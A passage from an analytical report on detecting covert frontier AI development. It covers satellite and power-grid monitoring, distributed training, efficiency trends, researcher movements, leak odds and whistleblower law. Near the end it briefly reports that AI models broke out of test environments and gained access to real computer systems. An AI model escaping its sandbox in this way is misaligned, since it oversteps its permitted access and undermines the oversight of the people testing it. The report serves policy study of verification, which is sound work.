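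A thousand candidates is realistic for large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that there are 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. With 30,000 candidates, the same classifier would raise 1,500 false alarms. For this reason *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, recommends satellite and infrared images especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites. But inspectors need permission to enter, so a foreign agency working alone would have to narrow the list some other way.

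### Training one model at many small sites

A developer might avoid the large building by spreading training across several sites. In ordinary training, all the chips work on one version of the model and exchange corrections after every batch of data, so developers put them close together on very fast connections. Distributed training divides the chips into groups, often called islands, with each group at a separate site. With a method called DiLoCo, each island trains its own full copy of the model for several steps before exchanging updates with the others. Because the islands communicate much less often, slower connections are enough. The method requires some extra computation, and it limits the size of the model because a full copy has to fit into each island's memory.

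The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, has proposed an international agreement under which owners would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI acknowledges that the first draft left a loophole. Somebody could train a model on many clusters that were each too small to register, and if inspectors found one, its operator could deny doing anything forbidden. MIRI therefore added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory per unregistered cluster. It calculates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. These figures are uncertain because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

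An island of 16 chips is far too small to find from its exterior. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) looks for its electricity use instead. A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts but draws about 80% of that in practice, or about 1 kilowatt per chip, so 16 chips draw about 16 kilowatts. Cooling adds about 60%, for a total of about 26 kilowatts. An average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts, so an island uses about as much as 20 homes and would stand out on any residential meter.

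An island would stand out less among businesses. Parshall estimates that about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, or 16%, use more than 25 kilowatts on average. But most businesses use much less power at night, while training runs around the clock, so a typical business's average use is about half of its peak and an island's is close to its peak. Parshall looked for ordinary buildings with nearly as steady use, defined as an average above 90% of the peak in a typical month. Among buildings averaging over 50 kilowatts, 6 of 796 in a collection of real meter data were that steady, compared with about 8 of 492,000 in a simulation of the national building stock.

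If the rate in the real data applied to all 492,000 buildings, inspectors would have to check about 3,700 innocent buildings, compared with 8 at the simulation's rate. The real data are not a representative sample, so the true number may be closer to the simulation's. Either number looks manageable for a national inspectorate. The test also covers larger buildings than a 26-kilowatt island would need, so it is somewhat indirect evidence about the smallest ones.

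### How many inspections a search would take

The steady pattern disappears if the island shares a meter with a much larger customer. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much electricity as the island, since a smaller host's usage would rise noticeably. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to host 16 chips. Inspectors could not tell from the meter which sites have an island, so they would choose sites at random.

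If a run uses S islands hidden among N possible hosts, and inspectors visit k of the hosts, each island escapes with probability 1 − k/N. All of them escape with probability of about (1 − k/N)^S. Setting this to 5% gives the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

k = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/S))

Training with 10²⁶ FLOP over two years would take about 131 islands of 16 chips. (The run described earlier, with 100,000 H100s for 90 days, would use about five times as much compute.) With 235,000 possible hosts, k is about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. For comparison, OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

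| Training compute (FLOP) | Islands of 16 chips | Inspections a year | If half of visits to an island miss it | If inspectors do not know the islands' size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,100 | 48,200 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,650 | 5,300 | 6,750 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 530 | 800 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more islands, and inspectors have to find only one. Developers would gain little by using fewer, larger islands, because fewer sites could host them. An island of 2,048 chips would need 3.3 megawatts, and Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites use five times that much. A small run of 10²⁵ FLOP is harder to catch, and finding it could take more inspections than OSHA makes.

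Parshall aims to find an island within two years, which is late for a warning because the run itself would last two years. The first year's inspections, half of the total, would have a 78% chance of finding one, so in more than one case in five the run would be half finished before anyone knew. The two-year figure also assumes that an agreement has already slowed progress in chips and methods. Parshall estimates that at today's rates of improvement, no run longer than about four and a half months is worth starting, because a later one with better hardware and methods would overtake it. A secret project today would therefore use more chips for less time, and inspectors would have to work much faster. After finding one island, they would still have to connect it to the others.

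Measurements higher up in the grid could narrow the search. A training run's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, and Parshall tests whether a detector could pick out this rhythm on the lines that supply whole neighborhoods. The main obstacle is again the base rate, since the United States has about 200,000 such lines. A detector that raised one false alarm per line per day would produce 6 million a month. Parshall calculates that a useful national search would need a rate at least ten million times lower, which nobody has shown to be achievable.

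### Stolen power in British Columbia

Utilities do find hidden loads of about this size. In British Columbia, indoor cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates from police seizure files that the lighting at each site used 20 to 32 kilowatts, which implies roughly 3,000 to 4,800 sites. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and compared the electricity entering each local line with the total billed to the customers on it. By the end of 2015, it had about 9,100 measurement points for these comparisons. It sent investigators where the totals did not match. BC Hydro says that the program cut theft by more than 80%.

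The case supports grid monitoring only indirectly. BC Hydro credits the reduction to its smart meters as a whole, and theft had been falling since 2012, before the comparison of local lines began. More importantly, the comparison only finds electricity that nobody pays for. It would miss an AI project that paid its bills, because the project's electricity would add equally to the two totals being compared. The utility also had a financial reason to look for thieves, and would have none to look for a paying customer unless a regulator asked it to. The growers had also been stealing electricity for years. BC Hydro estimated that the theft rose from 500 gigawatt-hours in 2006 to 850 in 2011, and Parshall thinks the utility was catching perhaps a tenth of the stealing sites each year before it had smart meters.

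A government can photograph another country from space without permission. To use that country's grid data, it needs the state's cooperation, because the meters belong to the state's utilities, and it has to trust that nobody has altered the readings. Parshall claims success only for the domestic case, in which the authorities trust their own measurements. Grid data are therefore most useful to a government searching its own territory for private projects, or to members of an agreement that gives inspectors access. They are of little use against a foreign state that is running the secret project itself. They also miss sites that generate their own electricity, as the Shackelford County campus will do with natural gas. A site of that size is easy to see from above, but a small one with its own generator could escape both methods.

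## What visible hardware does not show

An analyst who has found a data center and estimated how many chips it holds still does not know what the chips are being used for. Developers use the same hardware to train models, run experiments and answer customers' questions, and the cooling equipment looks the same in each case. A competitor may even be using a leading developer's site. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

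Much of the world's AI hardware is not used for frontier development. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025. Those developers also divide their hardware among several kinds of work. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. Similar estimates for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, based on their published finances, came to 12.3% and 22.6%. An outsider who assumed that OpenAI was using all its research hardware to train one model would have overestimated that model's size at least tenfold.

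### Recognizing training from power draw

The power use of a training run rises and falls about once a second, because thousands of chips calculate at high power and then draw less while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether a meter on a data center's power supply could pick out that cycle.

Operators keep measurements of whole facilities private, so the researchers simulated them. In one set, a large training run used 90% of the AI power. In the other, serving customers used that share. Eight small training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background in both. The main difficulty is that the cycle's speed varies, because no step can finish until the slowest chip does. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method used in sonar and searches for gravitational waves. Their program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping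 16-second pieces, measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency, and looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes only slowly from one piece to the next.

The alarm threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings without the large run. At that threshold, the program detected 96 to 100% of the training runs, depending on how much the cycle drifted. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the cycle was steady, but only 59% when it drifted slightly. Five minutes of readings are therefore nearly always enough for the program to detect a large training run if the operator is not trying to hide it.

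With a 1% false alarm rate for each five-minute period, an innocent facility would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. But when Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from a whole day, only 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent facilities triggered an alarm. An operator who disguises training can sometimes escape detection, but in the simulations most such runs were still detected within a day, and the disguise made training much more expensive.

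The method needs a meter that the operator cannot tamper with and that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Most American commercial customers have smart meters that record only every 15 minutes or every hour, according to Parshall, so a utility's existing billing data would not work. A foreign agency with only satellites could not use the method.

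Closer access to a chip can help outsiders tell what it is being used for. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. These are real measurements, unlike the simulated ones, but an inspector would have to get inside the server to repeat them.

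Even a correct alarm shows only that the power use has a training-like cycle. Some non-AI programs have the same kind of cycle, and AI systems that process large batches of requests offline can have it too. The simulation of customer service is the weakest part of the evidence, because Kimpson and colleagues could not check it against measurements from real facilities. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that recognizing workloads from power use would be difficult if a state tried to prevent it, but easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

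The alarm also does not show the size of the run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only weak limits on estimates of how much computation took place. The method is probably most useful at a site whose operator has promised to use it only to serve customers. An alarm would be expected at a leading developer's main research site, where some kind of training is nearly always going on.

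### From computing power to capability

An observer who somehow knew the exact number of operations in a training run would still not know how capable the model was, because of algorithmic progress. Researchers combine compute and the efficiency of the methods in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency here is relative to earlier methods. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did to get the same result, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP this year has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by last year's standard. Better training data and better algorithms can both improve efficiency.

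Nobody knows precisely how fast efficiency is growing. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the estimates and guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

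Other researchers look for newer models that match older ones with less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10, but the researchers consider the method quite unreliable because there were so few comparisons. The 60 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is an average across capability levels, weighted subjectively. Ho gives the median from the same work as 16.

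These numbers vary so much partly because companies rarely publish their training compute, and partly because benchmarks do not stay useful for long. Some of the statistical models also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho reports a criticism that this assumption could make one of his estimates up to nine times too high. Little is known publicly about the compute used in post-training, so all the estimates probably miss some of the recent gains there.

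The gains also appear to depend on the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained small models with older and newer methods. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the newer methods were only 7.9 times as efficient. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, mostly because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, benefits more from scale than the design it replaced. Ho warns that this extrapolates a long way from small experiments. If the extrapolation is right, a small project would gain much less from known improvements than the yearly averages suggest.

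### How efficiency shrinks a facility

Parshall calculates how much hardware a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need if it could take two years. The calculation assumes that each H100 achieves 40% of its rated 8-bit speed for 740 days without a break:

10²⁷ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 740 × 86,400) ≈ 19,800 chips

The chips and their cooling would draw about 32 megawatts, well above the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find sites. If efficiency then triples every year, the same capability will need a ninth of the compute two years later, or about 2,200 chips drawing about 3.5 megawatts with cooling. A site that small would probably escape a satellite search.

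The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Efficiency growth per year | Chips needed two years later | Power two years later | Time until 10 MW is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 8,800 | 14 MW | 34 months |
| 2× | 4,900 | 8 MW | 20 months |
| 3× | 2,200 | 3.5 MW | 13 months |
| 10× | 200 | 0.3 MW | 6 months |

Parshall uses 3× for today and 1.5× for a world where an international agreement restricts AI research. The other two rates are Ho's best guess and the bottom of his range.

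The 40% utilization is fairly high for a developer. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% during pre-training, mostly with 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed. On those assumptions, the original run would need 45,000 to 105,000 chips. With efficiency tripling every year, a copy two years later would need 5,000 to 11,700 chips and 8 to 19 megawatts. An inefficient operator would stay visible a little longer, but the power needed would fall from 19 megawatts to 10 within another seven months.

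The length of the run makes more difference, because a follower that trains more slowly needs fewer chips and less power at once and is therefore harder to detect. Parshall's two years come from the 1.5× scenario. To finish 10²⁷ FLOP in four and a half months, the longest run worth starting at today's rates, a developer would need about 107,000 chips and 170 megawatts. Two years later, a copy made at the same speed would still need 12,000 chips and 19 megawatts, though its developer could use distributed training to spread them over several sites.

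The dependence on scale probably does not change this much. A ninth of 10²⁷ FLOP is about 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest runs have probably already exceeded 10²⁶. Methods that work best at large scale should still work well at that size. The dependence on scale is a better reason to doubt that the same trend will soon make frontier capabilities achievable with a handful of chips. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) mentions the possibility that developers found methods that favor large runs because they were making their runs larger. Researchers who were short of chips might look for different methods.

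### Leaders grow while followers shrink

Efficiency gains make it cheaper to repeat an old result and let the biggest spenders achieve more for the same money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The leading companies did not buy less hardware in response to such savings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, their effective compute grows fifteenfold a year.

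Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will most likely appear first in the models of the largest investors and spread to others later. The leading project should therefore stay visible as long as more hardware brings better results. Current spending plans support this. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

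A developer's newest model does not always use its largest training run, though. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. An observer who expected a larger run for every new leading model would have been wrong about GPT-5, even though OpenAI's total computing capacity was still growing.

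The first project also needs computing for experiments, on top of its final run. If the final run took the same share of research computing as OpenAI's did in 2024, a 32-megawatt run would be part of a project using more than 300 megawatts. This conversion is rough because Denain and Wu measure spending and because experiments use chips less efficiently. A follower who already knows what works should be able to skip many of the experiments. The evidence for this is thin, since the final run's higher share at MiniMax fits the idea but its share at Z.ai does not. Even at MiniMax's share, a copy with a 3.5-megawatt final run would need about 15 megawatts in all. That might be visible at a single site, but separate experiments are easy to run in different places.

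A hidden copy would come some time after the original. Suppose a leader reaches a dangerous capability with 10²⁷ FLOP, and a follower wants to repeat it using no more than 10 megawatts. The longer the follower waits, the less compute it needs, but the later it starts training. If efficiency triples every year, the follower would finish soonest by waiting about 21 months and then training for 11, which puts it 32 months behind. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the delay is about 19 months. Subtracting the 15 months assumed earlier for interpreting a sign and acting on it leaves 17 months of useful warning in the slower case and 4 in the faster one.

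Outsiders get this warning only if they learn of the leader's success right away and the follower has to train its own model. A follower that stole the leader's model would not have to train one, and Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few. Barnett, who works at MIRI, also expects that continued efficiency gains would eventually let developers train catastrophically dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. He therefore wants governments to be able to restrict research that makes AI training more efficient, as well as training runs. The research restrictions would have to start before the danger was obvious, because a published method can't be made secret again.

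### A breakthrough that needs little hardware

The argument that leaders stay visible depends on the first dangerous system coming from a large project. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks it probably won't (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025). He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence and that someone will discover a very different method that works more like the human brain. The brain shows that a learning algorithm can produce people who do science and run companies, and Byrnes argues that this algorithm must be fairly simple because its design fits in the genome.

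Byrnes guesses that the new method could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. In practice he expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s, fewer than the 16 that MIRI's proposed agreement would leave unregistered. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that, so he thinks knowing where all the giant data centers are would help only marginally. He also expects only perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research between the first impressive results and superintelligence, which would leave outsiders almost no time to react to those results.

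The hardware estimate is the most important part of this argument for detection, but Byrnes does not defend it in the essay. It rests on his views about what the brain computes. Barnett considers radically more efficient methods a more speculative danger than steady improvements to existing ones.

A reader named Ryan replied in more detail in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects researchers to find a weaker, less efficient version of the method first and make up for its inefficiency with a lot of hardware. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research. He also points out that the core ideas of language models are simple enough to explain in about 30 pages, yet took many years of work to develop.

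Another commenter added that evolution built the brain through small changes, each of which presumably had to be useful, so an incomplete copy should be useful too. A third disagreed, arguing that although engineers developed the steam engine in stages, someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answers that an incomplete version would not do anything that language models cannot already do, so nobody would have much reason to spend a fortune scaling it up.

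So the disagreement is largely about whether early versions would be good enough to attract money. Past experience supports Ryan's view, because the major advances in language models have come with increasing compute. But he would not claim that this rules out an exception, and a single one could be enough. Even if he is right, outsiders would get their extra year of warning only if they found out what the system on the large cluster could do.

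## What researchers' movements and disclosures reveal

The people who train a system usually find out what it can do long before anyone else. Outsiders can watch where these people go, and sometimes one of them talks. Movements tend to come first, because a company has to hire researchers before they can produce anything. But an insider who talks can reveal much more about how close a project is to success.

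### Hiring, transfers and disappearances

Companies that want to attract staff and investors publicize much of their recruitment. In June 2024, Amazon gave reporters an internal memo about its hiring of David Luan and four other founders of Adept, a startup that built AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer). According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024), they were to join Amazon's AGI group. Amazon released a preview of its own agent, Nova Act, in March 2025, so anyone who had read the news knew roughly what Amazon was trying to build about nine months before they could use it.

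Nine months is less than the 15 months assumed earlier for interpreting a sign and acting on it, even though Amazon was not hiding anything. A secret project could approach researchers privately and ask them not to update their online profiles. Rival laboratories would probably notice first, because they would be losing them.

Several specialist hires are more informative than one. If an organization with no AI products recruits both people who have run large training jobs and engineers who know how to connect tens of thousands of chips, it is probably preparing to train a large model.

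Travel limits are another sign. A government that thinks researchers know valuable secrets may discourage them from going abroad, and conference organizers and foreign colleagues will notice their absence. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. By then DeepSeek's models had drawn worldwide attention, so the advice confirmed the government's interest but came too late to warn outsiders about the models.

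Experts who join a secret project may also stop publishing and speaking in public. Their co-authors might notice within months, but many people go quiet for ordinary reasons, such as changing careers, having children or joining a startup that hasn't announced its work. Suppose an agency follows 1,000 researchers, and 50 of them go quiet for such reasons each year. If a secret project took 20 more, the increase would be hard to detect from the total, unless the 20 had the same specialty or moved to the same city.

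Studies of AI talent can show which countries train and attract researchers, but not what a particular group is working on. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* cites a figure from the think tank MacroPolo that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, judging by where they took their undergraduate degrees. MacroPolo drew its sample from researchers with papers at a leading machine learning conference, so a researcher who stops publishing disappears from the sample.

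### How few people a frontier project needs

Watching people would be more practical if only a few of them mattered. Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research laboratory, told Heath in a 2025 interview, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, that the number of people he would trust with a very expensive training run was "probably sub-150". He said another 500 or so would be extremely valuable contributors if enough of the 150 were already on the project, and put the total at probably less than 1,000.

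MIRI's draft treaty cites the figure of 150 in its notes. The treaty would allow inspectors to interview researchers who had worked on banned topics, monitor their employment and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also rely on whistleblowers to help verify a research ban. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Without one, foreign observers have no right to interview anyone.

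Luan's number is one expert's judgment, and nobody has published the list of names. The list would also go out of date quickly. Luan told Heath that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. A secret project could therefore recruit mostly able newcomers, along with a few veterans. An agency that watched the 150 people on the list might notice the veterans leaving their old jobs, but it would miss most of the team.

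### The odds that somebody talks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of how long a group can keep a secret. He used it to argue against conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. In its simplest form, each of N people has the same small chance p of exposing the secret in any year, independently of the others. Over t years the expected number of leaks is pNt, and the chance of at least one is:

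chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−pNt)

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and bad science in the FBI's forensic laboratory. He assumed that each secret had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. For PRISM he used the agency's whole staff of 30,000 and a duration of six years:

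p ≈ ln 2 ÷ (30,000 × 6) ≈ 3.9 per million

Grimes's published value of p, 4.09 per million, is slightly higher because his formula has 1 − (1 − p)^N where the simple version has pN. For 100,000 people over two years, his formula gives a 49% chance of exposure and the simple one gives 56%. His *Correction* (2016) fixed an error that matters only when the number of people changes over time, so it does not affect these results. The FBI case gave a value of p about 60 times higher, and the table shows the effect.

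| People who could leak | Chance of exposure in two years, at 4.09 per million | At the FBI rate, 245 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 56% | Nearly 100% |

A leak also has to come early enough. If the dangerous capability arrives after two years and outsiders need 15 months to interpret a leak and respond, only a leak in the first nine months helps. At the lower rate, the chance of a leak in that time is 26% among 100,000 people and 0.3% among 1,000. At the FBI rate, the chance among 1,000 people is 17%. An insider's account may take less time to interpret than a satellite image, so a later leak could still help.

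Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects to nearly every step of this estimate. Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the true rate could be much lower. Grimes admits this bias is possible but thinks his other assumptions more than offset it. Hagen also criticizes one of these, the use of whole-agency staff numbers, which lowers the estimate. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, p would be about 100 times higher.

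This matters for a small AI project because N and p have to describe the same people. For a core team of 150, a rate based on an agency's entire staff gives a 0.1% chance of exposure over two years, while a rate based on 300 informed people gives about 11%. The model is therefore much better at showing why a secret project would stay small than at estimating its odds of exposure.

The Manhattan Project shows how far the model can be from reality. According to AI Frontiers, the project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. At the lower rate, the model gives a project of that size a 65% chance of exposure within two years, yet the American public did not learn of it until the bombing of Hiroshima. Most of the workers did not know what they were building. Soviet spies found out, but they had no reason to tell anyone except their own government. Grimes's model assumes that any leak exposes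 the secret to everyone, whereas a recruited source may warn only one government.

### Why AI companies may leak at a different rate

*Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members risk little and gain a lot by leaving. An NSA employee who leaks classified files risks prison, while AI company staff mainly risk their careers and money, sometimes a lot of it. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, told reporters that he had left two months before his equity would have vested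 (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

Both spoke out anyway, and journalists regularly learn about unreleased models from company staff. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the leading laboratories since 2023. If those laboratories had employed an average of 10,000 people over three years, five such events would be about 170 per million person-years, roughly 40 times Grimes's lower rate of 4 per million. The comparison is loose, because the staff number is illustrative and most of these people were giving their opinions, not revealing secrets. But it suggests that 4 per million is too low for companies run as these are now.

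A government project, or a company that adopted a government's security rules, could lower the rate of disclosures. After Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance in 2013, the NSA began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks and monitoring employees for unusual behavior, according to AI Frontiers. An AI project that wanted similar security might have to turn away many of the people it needed, since background checks can take years and are harder for researchers with ties to a rival country. Others might refuse to join. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. Their departures could alert outsiders.

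### What insiders have disclosed so far

The best-known disclosures have been about how the companies behave and where they are heading.

| Date | Disclosure | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Kokotajlo refuses OpenAI's exit terms | Departing staff could lose equity if they did not promise never to criticize the company |
| June 2024 | Open letter from 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing their concerns |
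| July 2026 | Open letter from more than 1,100 staff of frontier AI companies | Many insiders, some of them senior, wanted the US government to support tools for pacing AI development |
| September 2026 | Coxon resigns from Anthropic | A researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI thought they were putting their race ahead of safety |

None of these people revealed a project that outsiders had not known about, or a particular dangerous capability in an unreleased model. Coxon wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. He also said that some people working on AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. These statements are evidence of what insiders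 expect, but an observer can't learn from them how many months away the capability is. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves provided more concrete evidence that summer when they announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems.

Huamani reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two days after he resigned, news broke that senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill, and people with knowledge of the talks said his resignation was a large part of the reason (LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). So the 9 months assumed earlier for a government to act can start almost at once if a disclosure gets enough attention.

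Many disclosures have little effect. Hagen notes that Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said publicly in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees later came forward as well, but little changed until Snowden supplied documents in 2013. In the Tuskegee case, the researchers had published their results in medical journals. A group that included a Public Health Service employee sent The New York Times and The Washington Post an editorial condemning the study, but nothing happened.

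An AI researcher who announced that a secret model could automate AI research would also struggle to be believed, because the public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI. Internal correspondence or logs of the model's work would be much more convincing. But they are harder to take out of the building, and an employee who took them could face more legal trouble than one who only expressed concern.

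### Legal protection for whistleblowers

American law gives only limited protection to AI employees who report dangers. Sayidali and colleagues, who want more, write that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but protections for private employees mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts. If an employee had foreseen that an OpenAI model would break out of its test environment and had warned the government, the law might not have protected them, because the danger did not clearly involve anything illegal.

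California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some safety warnings, but only those about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who is covered. The new protections are for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed an undeclared training run while maintaining the network would probably not qualify.

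Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" danger standard to AI company employees. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill and added contractors. Neither was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. Covering contractors could matter a lot for early warning, because many people who build and maintain data centers do not work for the AI developer.

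In the European Union, the AI Act applies the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, with full protection due from August 2026. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report must prove that it had another reason. That rule would help in cases like one from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI cited misconduct, which she denies, and said the firing was unrelated to her objection.

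Under the directive, people who go public are generally protected only if they have first reported to the authorities and seen no adequate response, usually within three months. There is an exception for imminent danger to the public. An employee unsure whether the exception applied might wait the three months, which would give the public that much less warning.

### Small teams and the people around them

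Luan's description of frontier research suggests that a project could be easier to keep secret because it needs few people. He told Heath that "tiny teams with lots of compute are the correct recipe", and that adding people to model training brings unusually poor returns. Even in a large company, only a few people may need to know the most sensitive facts. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that most of a laboratory's work does not require direct access to the full model.

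AI could make the team smaller still. A company could give much of the research to AI systems, which cannot quit or meet a journalist, and use other systems to monitor the remaining staff. A few senior researchers might then direct work that once took hundreds of people. But the company would have to trust the AI systems, and staff moved to other projects might guess why they had been moved.

The usual reply is that a project needs many people besides its researchers to supply the chips, build the data center, connect it to the grid and replace broken parts. Luan himself said that each of the main remaining research problems on the way to AGI would need a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, even $10 billion would pay for about 260 megawatts, 26 times the size at which satellites can reliably detect sites.

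Like satellite images, though, these workers can reveal more about whether a large facility exists than about what it is for. An electrician can describe the building and perhaps the chips, but is unlikely to know how well the latest model does on a test. A developer that uses a data center it already has doesn't need new builders. The relevant N for judging closeness is therefore nearer to Luan's hundreds than to the thousands who work on the site.

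Keeping secrets within the core team would probably slow the project down, though. Luan explained that in training a model, unlike in ordinary software, every decision affects every other, because the whole team is producing a single model. People who work on pre-training, post-training and speed need to know what the others are doing. If their manager lets them talk, almost anyone on the team could describe most of the project to an outsider.

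## What publications, leaks and unreleased models reveal

AI companies publish a good deal about their research, mostly to attract customers, investors and staff. Outsiders can work out part of what a company is doing from its papers, test scores and product announcements alone. But companies explain their methods much less than they used to, and some of the results they announce come from models they can use internally but have not released.

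### Papers, patents and test scores

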